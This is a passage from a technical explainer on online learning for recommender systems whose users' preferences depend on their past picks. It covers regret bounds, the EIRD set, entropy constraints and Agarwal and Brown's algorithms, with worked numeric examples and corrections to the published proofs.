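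The lowest floor, (k − 1)/(n − 1), comes from *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*. This floor guarantees that the EIRD set contains the uniform distribution, in which every item has the same share. In the least favourable models, the set contains only that distribution and would be empty with any lower floor. The paper's regret bound requires a slightly higher floor, so that the set also contains the distributions close to uniform. The bound also assumes that the site knows the preference model and learns what every item would have earned.

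In the part of their 2024 paper that uses the EIRD set, Agarwal and Brown assume a slightly higher floor of k/n. Their algorithm has to learn the scores and works with bandit feedback. This floor leaves a little room around the uniform distribution, and they remark that the set may not be particularly large.

The floor of k²/n on λ comes from Agarwal and Brown's first paper, which did not yet have the menu-time test. Their proof builds up equal shares step by step, always showing the items that have fallen behind. Each of these items is in every menu, so the user picks it with probability at least λ/k. Any other item appears in at most a fraction k/n of the menus, so its share cannot grow faster than that. The items that are behind are sure to catch up if λ/k is at least k/n, that is, if λ is at least k²/n.

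The proof uses this floor to show only that the EIRD set contains all distributions whose shares lie within (k − 1)/(n(n − 1)) of 1/n. For 100 items and menus of five, these shares are between 0.96% and 1.04%. The algorithm needs this small region to learn the user's preferences. The menu-time test shows that the same floor allows shares of up to 5.9%, so the early proof assumed a much higher floor than its conclusion needed.

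### Entropy and the diversity requirement

In the first paper, the site must also keep the user's picks varied. Agarwal and Brown measure variety by entropy, which for an item distribution v is

H(v) = −Σ vᵢ · log vᵢ

Items with no share contribute zero. Entropy is zero if the user always picks the same item, log m if the picks are split equally among m items, and at its maximum, log n, if all n items have equal shares. With natural logarithms, the viewer with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% has an entropy of 1.03, the same as an equal split among 2.8 items. The diversity requirement, or entropy constraint, sets a minimum c for the entropy of the user's picks over the whole run.

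A theorem in the paper connects this requirement with the EIRD set. Let g be the gap between the maximum entropy and the required minimum, so that c = log n − g, and let τ be a measure of accuracy. The theorem assumes that

- τ is at least exp(−g), and
- the score floor λ is at least k² · exp(g/τ) / n.

Every distribution with entropy of at least c is then within a constant times τ of some distribution in the EIRD set. Distance here is total variation, the fraction of picks that would have to move to other items to turn one distribution into the other.

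The proof uses a lemma that Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues applied in 2017 to finding the most biased coins in a large collection. The lemma is that a distribution with nearly maximal entropy is a mixture of pieces, each close to an equal split among at least n/exp(g/τ) items, plus a remainder with weight at most a constant times τ. Given the assumed floor, the EIRD set contains the equal split among any group of items that large. The set is convex, so it also contains every mixture of these equal splits, and one such mixture is close to the original distribution.

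The conditions are hard to satisfy. Since no score exceeds 1, the floor cannot either. With 100 items and menus of five, exp(g/τ) can therefore be at most 4, and the two conditions conflict for any τ below 0.5. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so at this size the theorem provides almost no information. Even with a million items and a floor of 0.25, τ must be at least about 0.18. The result describes the limit of very large collections.

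At realistic sizes, entropy can also be a poor guide to which distributions are reachable. Suppose a user gives 40% of picks to one item and divides the rest equally among 99 others. The entropy is 3.43, the same as for an equal split among about 31 items. With a floor of 0.25 and menus of five, the user's distribution can lie far outside the EIRD set, because the favourite's share may be capped at 5.9%. An equal split among 20 items has a lower entropy, 3.00, but is certain to be in the set because each share is only 5%. Limiting each item's share directly would therefore match the EIRD set better than an entropy constraint does. Agarwal and Brown's algorithm could use such a limit, since they note that it works with any convex constraint that leaves a small region around the uniform distribution.

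### Does diversity help the platform?

Agarwal and Brown see a "synergy" between showing diverse content and keeping regret low. They argue that diverse content keeps users out of habits that are hard to reverse, which can make the platform's own problem tractable. They offer this as a reason for platforms to adopt diversity requirements, beyond any benefit to users.

The theorem supports a narrower version of this claim. A platform that already has to keep its users' picks varied loses little by also restricting its benchmark to the EIRD set, provided the score floor is high enough. However, regret is measured against distributions that are both in the EIRD set and sufficiently diverse. Adding a diversity requirement can only shrink that benchmark, so regret may be lower simply because the best remaining distribution has a lower reward. The case for a synergy is stronger if the highest-reward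 item tends to lose its value after users form a habit around it, as when advertisers withdraw from rabbit-hole content.

The score floor is the more serious difficulty. To guarantee that a user can divide all picks equally among any m items, the floor has to be at least (k − 1)/(m − 1), however large the collection is. For 20 items and menus of five, this is 0.21, so someone with no interest in chess would have to be at least a fifth as likely to pick a chess clip as their favourite kind of clip whenever both were in the menu. The same would have to hold for every other subject on the site. A floor of k²/n is much lower for large collections, only 0.0025 with 10,000 items and menus of five, but it guarantees only distributions that spread the picks over at least 1,601 items.

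The 2024 paper also weakens the general argument for diversity. If users gradually forget their past choices and their scores roughly follow familiarity, a site can compete with nearly the whole simplex, even with a very low floor. The link between diversity and low regret is therefore strongest for users who never forget.

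## What no recommender can guarantee

The EIRD set is a conservative benchmark because it excludes every item distribution that is unreachable at even one possible memory. One more demanding benchmark is the best item distribution in the IRD set of a user with uniform memory, in which all items have equal shares. Another is the best menu distribution, a fixed set of probabilities from which the site draws its menu each round. In their first paper, Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against either. Both proofs use two-item menus and scores that are linear functions of a single item's share. The recommender knows the preference model from the start in both, so failure to learn what the user likes cannot be the cause.

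### When one item reduces the appeal of another

Item 1 earns α in each of the first T/2 rounds, and item 2 earns β in each round after that. Nothing else earns anything. With very many items and a tiny score floor, the scores are approximately

- item 1: 0.5 + 0.5v₁
- item 2: 0.5 − 0.5v₁
- every other item: 0.5

where v₁ is item 1's share of memory. At the uniform memory, v₁ is close to zero and all the scores are about equal, so a menu of items 1 and 2 splits the picks evenly. The even split is therefore in the IRD set there, and it becomes the benchmark. With α = 1, β = 22 and 2,000 rounds, it is worth 1,000 × 0.5 + 1,000 × 11 = 11,500.

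Now suppose that the user of an actual recommender picks item 1 in a share p of the first 1,000 rounds, which earns 1,000p. Those picks stay in memory. Even at round 2,000, item 1's share is at least p/2, so item 2 scores at most 0.5 − 0.25p. The other item in the menu scores at least 0.5. The chance that the user picks item 2 is then at most

(0.5 − 0.25p) / (1 − 0.25p) = (2 − p) / (4 − p)

The limit is lower in the rounds before that, when the early picks make up a larger share of memory. The recommender's total is therefore at most 1,000p + 22,000(2 − p)/(4 − p).

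| Item 1's share of early picks (p) | Early reward | Late reward, at most | Total, at most | Shortfall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 500 |
| 25% | 250 | 10,267 | 10,517 | 983 |
| 50% | 500 | 9,429 | 9,929 | 1,571 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 7,333 | 8,333 | 3,167 |

The total falls as p rises, so the shortfall is at least 500, or 0.25 per round. The shortfall per round is the same in longer runs, so the regret grows linearly. Rescaling the rewards so that the largest is 1 reduces the shortfall to about 0.011 per round, but the regret is still linear.

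Even a site that knew the rewards in advance could not close this gap. It could earn 11,000 by keeping item 1 out of every menu and showing item 2 alongside some third item in every late round. No site could earn the remaining 500, because the benchmark includes item 1's early rewards and also assumes that item 2 keeps its full appeal, as if the user's memory had stayed uniform throughout.

A site that showed items 1 and 2 in every round would do far worse. Each pick of item 1 makes another more likely, and by round 1,000 item 1 would have about 98% of the picks on average. Item 2 would get about seven picks in the second half, and the site would earn about 1,145.

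The published proof contains a small slip. For p up to one third, the early reward alone falls short by at least α · (T/2) · (1/2 − 1/3) = αT/12, but the paper gives αT/6. Its bound for larger p, αT/4 when β is at least 22α, is correct. The regret is still linear in T with the corrected constant.

*Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* proves a more general version of this obstacle, for any system whose state responds to a controller's actions. If every available action near some target state moves the state by more than a fixed distance, the controller cannot stay near the target, and for some sequences of losses its regret against that target is linear. The even split cannot be maintained for the same reason. If a user's memory were half item 1 and half item 2, item 2 would score 0.25 and could get at most a third of the next picks.

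The EIRD set avoids the problem, but its best distribution can fall far short of the best possible reward. A user whose memory is all item 1 scores item 2 near zero, so no distribution in the EIRD set gives item 2 more than a tiny share. The best one gives item 1 half of all picks and is worth about 500. An algorithm could have no regret against that benchmark while earning less than 5% of the possible 11,000.

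### When the right menu depends on the future

A fixed menu distribution is a fairer comparison in one respect, because the site could use it from the first round and its reward includes its effect on the user's memory. But it is hard to know which distribution to use.

Agarwal and Brown construct a case with three special items, a, b and c. Their scores have the general form λ + (1 − ε)v, with ε larger than λ. Taking λ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 gives

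- item b: 0.05 + 0.9 times b's share of memory
- item c: 0.05 + 0.9 times c's share
- item a and all remaining items: 0.05 + 0.9 times (1 − b's share)

For the first 1,000 rounds, a and b each earn 1 and everything else earns 0. For the last 500 rounds, either all rewards drop to 0, or c earns 10, b earns 0 and every other item earns −10.

In the early rounds, the best menu is a and b, since every pick earns 1. A menu of b and c earns half as much, because the two items are symmetrical and c earns nothing yet. But if c later becomes valuable and the site has shown b and c from the start, c gets half of the last 500 picks on average, and the site's expected total is 500 + 2,500 = 3,000.

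For example, a site might show a and b for 1,000 rounds, and the user might pick each 500 times. (A short run can be much less even, so the proof assumes a run long enough for the shares to settle.) When c becomes valuable, it has no share of memory and scores 0.05, while b scores 0.5. If the site switches to b and c, the user has only a 9% chance of picking c at first. Over the remaining 500 rounds, c gets about 53 picks on average instead of 250.

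Showing different menus would not help the site. During those 500 rounds, b's share of memory stays between one third and two thirds whatever the site shows, so every item that could appear beside c scores at least 0.35. c therefore gets fewer than 100 picks on average. The site earns less than 2,000 in total, and its regret is more than 1,000.

To be ready for the change, the site would have needed many early picks of c, each of which reduces the total reward by 1. If all rewards then drop to zero, the menu of a and b is best, with a total of 1,000, and a site that showed b and c throughout has a regret of about 500. The two futures are identical until round 1,000. A site can hedge by showing c some of the time, but the proof shows that regret is still proportional to T in at least one future. If c has few early picks, it needs about 500 more picks to match b, and only 500 rounds remain.

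A site that knew the future could achieve this benchmark, unlike the even split of items 1 and 2. A real site incurs regret because it must commit before it can tell from the rewards which commitment was right.

Agarwal and Brown give two further reasons for comparing recommenders with item distributions instead of menu distributions. Rewards depend on what the user picks, not on what the site shows, and the user's choices may take a long time to settle even if the menus never change.

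### Irreversible choices and regret

Arora and colleagues base their proof about policy regret on a single irreversible move, like the opening clip that puts a viewer off for good. Their adversary attaches a permanent penalty to an action that the learner is reasonably likely to take first. With three actions, at least one has a probability of at least one third of being taken first, so the expected policy regret is about T/3 or more. The learner in that proof doesn't know in advance how the adversary will react, whereas Agarwal and Brown's recommender knows exactly how the user will react to every menu and doesn't know only the future rewards.

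Arora and colleagues also show that learning becomes possible again when the adversary has limited memory. If the adversary responds only to the last m rounds, the learner can repeat each action for a batch of more than m rounds and judge it by its average loss, because only the first m rounds of each batch still reflect the previous action. If EXP3 chooses the actions, policy regret grows no faster than T to the power 2/3. But *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves that in games where actions also change a shared state, learning can be hard even against an adversary with no memory.

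Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, on the assumption that they can recover from any mistake. Those guarantees therefore don't cover irreversible harm. Their remedy is to let the learner ask a mentor a limited number of questions. A mentor could help a recommender avoid a menu with known bad effects, but in the example with items a, b and c, the mentor would have to know what advertisers will pay for next year.

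In their conclusion, Agarwal and Brown write that a recommender "cannot hope to optimize" over patterns that may send users down rabbit holes. The proofs support this only as a claim about guarantees, since they show that for some preference models and some sequences of rewards, every algorithm falls short by an amount proportional to T. Rabbit holes can still be profitable. If item 1 had earned 1 in all 2,000 rounds, a site that always showed items 1 and 2 would have earned about 1,975 out of a possible 2,000, by leading the user to pick item 1 almost every time. Linear regret in the worst case therefore does not protect users when rewards stay constant.

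Both constructions also use scores invented for the proofs, and Agarwal and Brown call their whole setting "stylized". The proofs don't show whether any real viewer loses interest in one subject because of another in this way.

### How long it takes to change a memory

Both constructions rely on the fact that a pick never leaves memory under equal weights. Suppose a viewer has picked cooking in 600 of the first 1,000 rounds. Cooking's share can't fall from 60% to 30% until the total reaches 2,000 rounds, because 600 is 30% of 2,000. That takes 1,000 more rounds if the site keeps cooking out of every menu, and longer otherwise.

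The general rule follows from the same count. If item j has share vⱼ after t rounds and share wⱼ after a larger number of rounds, s, then s · wⱼ cannot be less than t · vⱼ. Therefore

s / t ≥ vⱼ / wⱼ = 1 + (vⱼ − wⱼ) / wⱼ ≥ 1 + (vⱼ − wⱼ)

The last step holds because wⱼ is at most 1. Agarwal and Brown print the last inequality reversed, but their theorem uses it correctly. The simplified bound on the right is much weaker than the ratio in the middle. In the cooking example, it requires 300 more rounds instead of 1,000.

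In a run of fixed length, this limits how much a recommender can still change an item's share. Halfway through, it can at most halve that share by the end. With a tenth of the run left, it can reduce a share of 60% to no less than 54%.

Moving back and forth takes many more rounds. Suppose a site alternates between observing a viewer at two memories, one with 60% cooking, 30% stunts and 10% news, and the other with cooking and stunts swapped. Each switch at least doubles the length of the history. Starting from 1,000 rounds, ten switches bring the total to at least 1,024,000, or about 56 years at 50 picks a day.

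The theorem extends this to any number of memories. Suppose that for every two memories in a list of m, some item's share is at least d higher in the first, and some other item's share is at least d higher in the second. Visiting all m memories, in any order, then takes at least (1 + d)ᵐ⁻¹ rounds. This holds even if the site can force the user to pick any item and learns the user's exact scores at each memory it reaches. Under equal weights, an algorithm that has to observe the user at many distant memories is therefore impractical. The bound does not apply to an algorithm that can infer the scores at distant memories from observations at nearby ones.

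Forgetting removes this obstacle, though very short memories create a different one. With a discount factor of 0.95, cooking's share can fall from 60% to 30% in 14 rounds, however long the history is. Agarwal and Brown rely on this in their 2024 paper, where one guarantee requires the memory horizon to grow more slowly than T. They note that their earlier theorem makes some such condition necessary, since rewards could otherwise change after the recommender can no longer move the user's memory very far.

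The slower, square-root forgetting in the Deezer study lies between these cases. If a memory vector used those weights, 1,000 old picks would lose half their share of memory after about 333 new ones, and 10,000 old picks after about 3,333. Reversing a habit would take a third as long as under equal weights, but still in proportion to the length of the history.

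## Learning and steering a user who never forgets

Under equal-weight memory, a recommender cannot practically visit many distant memories to see how the user behaves at each. The algorithm in Agarwal and Brown's first paper observes the user only at memories close to uniform. It infers the user's behaviour at all other memories from these observations, then uses the rest of the run to earn rewards.

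### Measuring the scores

The learning stage uses three subroutines. One of them, UniformPad, evens out the user's history by showing the k items the user has picked least often in every round, regardless of how much they earn or how little the user likes them. This works if the score floor is at least k²/n.

MoveTo shifts the user's memory to a chosen point near uniform. Suppose a user has picked each of 100 items 10,000 times, and the site needs to observe the user when one item makes up 1.02% of all past picks and another makes up 0.98%. Over the next million rounds, the user has to pick the first item 10,400 times, the second 9,600 times and each remaining item 10,000 times. To achieve this, the site always shows the items that still need the most picks.

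Query measures the scores at that point. The site shows a series of menus that all contain the same reference item, and each other item appears in only one menu. With five kinds of clip and three per menu, two menus are enough. In this example, the site shows each menu 1,000 times.

| | Cooking | Stunts | News | Music | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from the first menu | 500 | 300 | 200 | | |
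| Picks from the second menu | 400 | | | 500 | 100 |
| Score relative to cooking | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The viewer never chose between stunts and music, but the site can compare the two by comparing each with cooking. This gives only the ratios of the scores, which are all the site needs.

Every pick enters the user's memory, so the memory changes during a query. After m picks, q more can shift at most a fraction q/(m + q) of the memory from some items to others. A query of 10,000 rounds after a million picks therefore shifts less than 1% of the memory, and scores that depend smoothly on memory change little while the site measures them. The same slow updating makes old habits hard to undo.

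A longer query reduces the sampling error but lets memory drift further. To keep the errors from sampling and drift near a small number ε, the algorithm uses queries of about 1/ε² rounds and a history of about 1/ε³ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ε = 0.01, each query lasts about 10,000 rounds and the history about a million. After each query, the site uses MoveTo again to return the memory to uniform before querying the next point.

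### From nearby memories to all of them

These measurements are useful only if a model's scores near one memory determine its scores everywhere. Agarwal and Brown call a class of preference models locally learnable if there is a memory v* and a procedure that can use approximate scores at a limited number of points near v* to estimate the scores at every possible memory to within ε. The procedure must work for every model in the class, however small the region around v*, provided the measurements are accurate enough.

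Polynomials have this property. Suppose a viewer's liking for cooking clips first rises and then falls with their share v of memory, following the score 0.3 + 2v − 2v². With 100 items, the site might measure this score at three shares:

- at 0.5%, the score is 0.30995
- at 1%, it is 0.31980
- at 1.5%, it is 0.32955

Only one polynomial of degree two passes through these three points, so the site can calculate that the score would be 0.8 at a share of 50%, although the viewer has never been near that share. Determining a polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 points. Each query gives only ratios, so the site also has to put measurements from different memories on one scale. If each item's score depends only on its own share, the site can keep a third of the items at exactly 1/n while it moves the others. The scores of those fixed items do not change, so the site can use them as a common reference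 across queries.

The calculation is extremely sensitive to measurement error. If the site measured the middle score as 0.3199 instead of 0.3198, the predicted score at 50% would be −0.16, which is not a possible score. To keep the error at 50% below 0.1, the site needs measurements accurate to about 0.00001, which takes more than a billion picks. The published proof also uses a much smaller region. For 100 items and menus of five, it allows shares to differ from 1% by at most about 0.02 percentage points, which makes the required number of picks several hundred thousand times larger. The menu-time test shows that a wider region is reachable, so a better proof could reduce the number of picks.

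Agarwal and Brown prove local learnability for three other classes. In two of them, an item's score is a polynomial of degree d in the shares of several items. The number of memories at which their procedure measures the user then grows roughly as n to the power d, where n is the number of items. In one of these classes, with 100 items and scores that include products of two shares, the procedure measures the user at 24,553 memories and has to move the user to each one.

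The last class contains sums of a few waves, called sparse Fourier functions. The site can tell two waves apart only in a region wide enough for them to get out of step. In the tiny region that the proof allows for 100 items, their frequencies would have to differ by something like thousands of cycles over the full range of shares, which rules out a user who goes through three or four phases.

Functions made of separate pieces are not locally learnable. Suppose one viewer scores cooking at 0.3 whatever its share, while another scores it at 0.3 up to a share of 10% and progressively higher beyond that. Their scores are identical near 1%, so a recommender that only measures scores there cannot tell them apart. Neural networks with ReLU units, a common type, are not locally learnable for the same reason, since their output is made of straight pieces joined at kinks.

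Agarwal and Brown describe local learnability as essentially necessary, because visiting many distant memories takes exponentially many rounds. That argument applies to algorithms that learn the whole preference model before they start collecting reward. In their 2024 paper, they call the condition "somewhat strong" and replace it with smoothness alone.

### Finding a better distribution from single rewards

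Once the site has estimated the scores, it can choose an item distribution and work out which menus will produce it. It still has to learn from bandit feedback which distribution gives the most reward.

Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2008), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, studied this kind of problem using the example of a company that divides its advertising budget among several channels each week and then learns only its total profit. If the company knew the gradient, the direction in which profit rises fastest, it could shift its spending a little that way each week. But it can try only one budget a week, and the market may change before it can try another to estimate the gradient. Their method, FKM, estimates the gradient from one observation per round.

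For example, suppose the site offers only cooking, which earns 0.7, and stunts, which earn 0.4. If cooking has share x, the average reward is 0.4 + 0.3x, so the gradient is 0.3. Starting from x = 0.5, the site tosses a coin to decide whether to aim for 0.6 or 0.4. It then divides the reward by the step size, 0.1, and negates the result if the step was downwards.

- A step up earns 0.58 on average, so the estimate is 5.8.
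- A step down earns 0.52 on average, so the estimate is −5.2.

Both estimates are far from 0.3, but they average exactly 0.3. In d dimensions, the site draws a random unit vector u, aims for x + δu and uses (d/δ) · reward · u as its estimate. It then moves x a short distance along that estimate.

A small step size δ makes the estimates very noisy, which adds regret proportional to √T/δ. A large δ takes the site further from the distribution it currently estimates to be best, and forces it to keep x away from the edge of the allowed set so that x + δu is always inside. Both effects add regret proportional to δT. The two terms are equal when δ is T^(−1/4), which makes each of them T^(3/4).

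### Keeping targets within reach

FKM assumes that the learner knows the allowed set in advance. The natural choice here is the part of the EIRD set that meets the entropy constraint, but computing it would require checking infinitely many memories. Agarwal and Brown therefore have the site start with every distribution that meets the constraint and, after each pick, remove those it could not produce at the user's new memory. The allowed set shrinks but always contains the benchmark, apart from small errors in the estimated scores.

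When a cut leaves x outside the set, the site moves it to the nearest allowed point. In a convex set, this never takes x further from any distribution still in the set. The best distribution in the benchmark stays in the set after every cut, so these moves never take x further from it, and the usual analysis of FKM still works.

Agarwal and Brown call their version Robust Contracting FKM (RC-FKM), where "robust" refers to its handling of errors in the estimated scores. Each round of the reward stage has five steps.

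1. The site adds a random step to x to get a target distribution.
2. PlayDist takes the estimated scores at the user's current memory and finds a random choice of menu that would produce the target if those scores were correct.
3. The site draws a menu, the user picks an item and the site collects its reward.
4. The site turns the reward into a gradient estimate and moves x.
5. The site updates the memory vector and the allowed set, and moves x back inside if necessary.

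Suppose that the true scores of cooking, stunts and news are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, but the site has estimated the score of news as 0.22. Its target is 40% cooking, 35% stunts and 25% news. With menus of two, PlayDist gives these probabilities:

- stunts and news: 46.9%
- cooking and news: 38.8%
- cooking and stunts: 14.3%

With these menus, the user actually picks cooking 40.6% of the time, stunts 36.0% and news 23.4%. The 10% error in one score moved about 1.6% of the picks away from news.

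RC-FKM treats such a shift as a small adversarial perturbation and requires only that its length is at most ε. It keeps x an extra distance ε from the edge, so even a shifted target meets the constraints. This margin is possible only if the final allowed set contains a ball around the uniform distribution with a radius r larger than δ + ε.

### The guarantee

Agarwal and Brown prove that the whole algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms, against the best distribution that is both in the EIRD set and sufficiently diverse. The theorem has several conditions:

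- The score floor is at least k²/n.
- The scores are smooth and belong to a locally learnable class that the site knows in advance.
- The number of memories to visit does not depend on the accuracy required, and the measurement error that the class tolerates is proportional to ε.
- The user weights all past picks equally, and the site sees every pick.

With high probability, the user's final history also comes within order T^(−1/4) of meeting the entropy constraint.

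The learning stage takes about 1/ε³ rounds, during which the site may earn nothing. The remaining error in the scores then reduces the reward by about ε per round, or εT in total. The two losses are equal when ε is T^(−1/4), and both are again T^(3/4). A better method for the reward stage would therefore improve the overall rate only if the site also learned the scores faster.

Better methods exist for simpler problems. If the allowed set is fixed and known and the reward is linear in the chosen point, as it is here, the best possible regret is of order √T, according to *Kernel-based methods for bandit convex optimization* (2016). For general convex losses on a known set, Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues (2026) also achieve a √T rate in *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret*, and their regret grows more slowly with the dimension than that of earlier methods.

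It is not clear whether a √T rate is possible with menus and equal-weight memory, and Agarwal and Brown leave the optimal rate open. *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* obtains √T when preferences are known and every item's reward is revealed, but it also assumes that memory never updates more slowly than some fixed speed, which excludes equal weights.

Researchers have made more progress on a related problem, linear bandits with memory, in which the learner's recent actions alter later rewards. The best guarantee there was also of order T^(3/4), but *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (2026) attributes that rate to loose analysis rather than to memory. *Bellman-Centric Learning* (2026) then proved a bound in which the part due to memory hardly grows with T and the rest grows as √T. These models have no menus, and only a limited number of recent actions affect rewards,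 so the results may not apply to a user who never forgets.

### How many rounds does it take?

Regret of T^(3/4) means average regret of T^(−1/4) per round. The table ignores constants and logarithms, and assumes 50 picks a day.

| Rounds | Time needed | Average regret at T^(3/4) | Average regret at √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 days | 10% | 1% |
| 1 million | 55 years | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 5,500 years | 1% | 0.01% |

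*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (Lattimore, 2024) gives a general formula for converting regret into a number of rounds. If the regret after T rounds is A · T^p, reducing the average regret per round to e takes about (A/e)^(1/(1−p)) rounds. Halving the average takes 16 times as many rounds when p = 3/4 and four times as many when p = 1/2. Lattimore also remarks that simple methods of this type converge slowly, while the complicated ones are hard to implement and tune.

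The constants make the picture much worse. RC-FKM's own regret bound sets δ to T^(−1/4) and requires the radius r to be larger than δ. A share cannot fall below zero, so r can never exceed 1/n. T must therefore be greater than n⁴, which is 100 million for 100 items. The proof guarantees only a radius of about 0.0004 with menus of five, and this raises the requirement to more than 37 trillion rounds. The full algorithm makes δ smaller in proportion to r, which avoids the requirement but makes the gradient estimates noisier by the same factor. (The theorem gives r as being of order k²/n, which would be 0.25 here, but a ball of that radius does not fit inside the simplex.)

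Such horizons are too long for a single user. Someone who picked 500 short clips a day would need more than 500 years to reach 100 million, and would have to follow the same preference model the whole time. A platform collects that many picks quickly across all its users, but the theorem does not cover pooling them, because each user has their own memory and may have a different preference model. Agarwal and Brown list groups of users with correlated preferences as a topic for future work. The theorem shows that learning is possible in principle against a user who never forgets, but it gives little indication of how well a real site would do.

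### Where the method breaks

Unlimited time would not prevent every failure. If the user's preferences lie outside the assumed class, the site still fits a polynomial to its measurements, and the fit may look perfect near the uniform memory. The errors appear later, when the memory has moved away from uniform and PlayDist misses its targets by more than ε. The site could detect this from the user's picks, but the algorithm does not use them to correct the estimated scores after the reward stage begins.

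A low score floor can stop the algorithm at its first step. Suppose one of 100 items always scores 0.01 and the others score 1. Even if the site includes the low-scoring item in every menu of five, the user picks it only about 0.25% of the time. UniformPad only works if that share reaches 1%, so the history never becomes uniform and the site cannot carry out the planned queries.

The model also leaves out influences other than the user's own picks, such as a friend's advice or an election. *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* analyses outside disturbances to a system that a controller is trying to steer. If each disturbance is small enough, regret grows in proportion to their total size, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. But if a single disturbance can be too large relative to the controller's power to move the system, regret can grow linearly with the number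 of rounds, even when the disturbances' total size is very small.

For the menu model, the paper measures that power by how fast memory updates. At a speed of 0.05 per round (a memory horizon of 20), a disturbance may cover just under 5% of the distance to the edge of the state space. These results do not cover equal weights, but the same reasoning suggests that the tolerance would keep shrinking as the history grew. The site could then take a very long time to undo the effect of one eventful week.

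Finally, the site may not see the user's whole memory. If a viewer makes half of their picks on another service and never chooses cooking there, a cooking share of 60% in the site's records is really 30%. Query would still measure the viewer's current scores correctly, but the site would assign those scores to the wrong memory, and the fitted polynomial would be wrong everywhere else. A new user with years of viewing on other services causes the same problem.

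## Learning and steering a user who forgets

A user who forgets is easier to steer than one who never does, but a site's measurements of that user's preferences go out of date sooner. Agarwal and Brown (2024) write the memory horizon as a power of the number of rounds, T^c, which corresponds to a discount factor of γ = 1 − 1/T^c. With c = 1/2, roughly the last 1,000 picks dominate memory in a run of a million rounds. The exponent depends on the length of the run as well as the user, since the same horizon of 1,000 gives c = 3/8 in a run of 100 million rounds. The horizon itself, written H below, is often simpler to work with.

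### Measuring again and again

The 2024 algorithm measures the scores at the user's current memory, and measures them again once the memory has moved too far, instead of extrapolating from memories near uniform. It therefore works for any smooth preference model whose scores are always at least k/n.

The site first shows arbitrary menus for up to one memory horizon, because each pick changes a short history a lot. It then repeats three steps:

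1. It measures the scores with a series of menus that share a reference item.
2. It removes from the allowed set any distribution that it could not produce at the current memory.
3. It chooses targets from the allowed set, uses MenuDist to find menus for them, and collects rewards until the memory has moved a set distance.

Suppose the site needs scores accurate to within ε. Ignoring constants, measuring them takes about 1/ε² rounds, and the memory then stays close enough for about εH rounds. The site therefore spends a fraction 1/(ε³H) of its time measuring, and loses a further fraction ε of the reward to errors. The two losses are equal when ε is H^(−1/4). With a horizon H of 10,000, the error is 0.1, and the site measures for 100 rounds for every 1,000 rounds of use.

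The regret against the EIRD set is thus of order T · H^(−1/4), or T^(1 − c/4). With equal weights, c = 1 and the regret is of order T^(3/4), the same rate as in the first paper but now for any smooth preferences. In that case, the site measures less and less often, because it needs about the same number of measurements each time the history doubles.

The average regret per round is H^(−1/4) however long the run lasts, so the guarantee is sublinear only if the horizon H grows with the run. For a horizon of 1,000, the average is about 18%. The bound also contains a factor of (n/λ)^(3/2). With n = 100 items and a floor of λ = 0.05, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless the horizon is more than about 6 × 10¹⁹ picks.

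### Deferred Bandit Gradient

The site chooses its targets with Deferred Bandit Gradient, a new method for adversarial bandits. Unlike FKM, it targets the distribution it computes rather than a random point nearby, and it uses information about which item earned the reward. Like EXP3, it divides each reward by the probability of picking that item.

That division can produce huge numbers. If an item with a target share of 0.5% earns 0.8, the estimate is 160, and acting on it at once would throw the target far off course. The method therefore spreads each estimate over n/ε rounds. With 100 items and ε = 0.1, it spreads the 160 over 1,000 rounds, adding 0.16 to the item's gradient in each. Since the method keeps every target share at or above ε/n, no single observation ever adds more than 1 to a round's gradient. (The published pseudocode divides by the number of rounds twice, but the proof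 requires dividing only once.)

If the scores are accurate enough, the method has regret of order √T plus a term proportional to εT. It can also handle a shrinking allowed set, which Agarwal and Brown consider hard to do with EXP3. The overall rate under equal weights is still T^(3/4), because learning the scores is now the limiting step.

### Preferences that follow memory

The EIRD set can be empty for users who strongly prefer the familiar, so it is of little use for them. Agarwal and Brown prove a much stronger result for these users.

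They call a preference model scale-bounded, with constants λ > 0 and σ ≥ 1, if every item's score satisfies

(1/σ) · ((1 − λ)vᵢ + λ) ≤ fᵢ(v) ≤ σ · ((1 − λ)vᵢ + λ)

With λ = 0.001 and σ = 1.5, an item that makes up 40% of the user's memory scores between 0.27 and 0.60, while an item absent from memory scores between 0.0007 and 0.0015. Within these limits, the score can also depend on other items' shares of memory.

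Agarwal and Brown interpret the condition as a general preference for the familiar. It rules out users who tire of what they choose, as well as strong and lasting dislikes, because two items with the same share of memory can differ in score by at most a factor of σ², or 2.25 in this example. Someone who had watched as much chess as cooking would have to like the two to a similar degree. The condition therefore assumes much of what makes a user steerable.

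The benchmark for these users is the smoothed simplex. It contains every distribution of the form

(1 − φ) · x + φ · u

where x is any item distribution, u gives all items equal shares, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. The result is a slightly shrunken copy of the simplex. Agarwal and Brown's theorem uses φ = 4kλσ². For menus of five with λ = 0.001 and σ = 1.5, φ is 0.045. With 100 items, a target can then give one item 95.5% of the picks and each of the others 0.045%. The theorem also requires σ to be at most √(n/(2k)), which here means at least 23 items.

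This set shrinks when the link between familiarity and liking is weaker. If σ² is 10, scores at equal shares can differ by a factor of 10. In that case, φ rises to 0.2 and the largest target share falls to about 80%.

Menu time explains why such lopsided targets are possible. If the user's memory already matches the 95.5% target, the favourite has a high score because of its large share. Even if it scores as low as the definition allows and every other item scores as high as possible, its menu time is only 0.34, well below the limit of 1, so the site can keep the user at this distribution indefinitely. From any memory in the smoothed simplex, the site can also produce every distribution in the set within a distance λφ of that memory, so it can push the memory slightly in any direction that stays within the set.

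### Walking the memory towards a target

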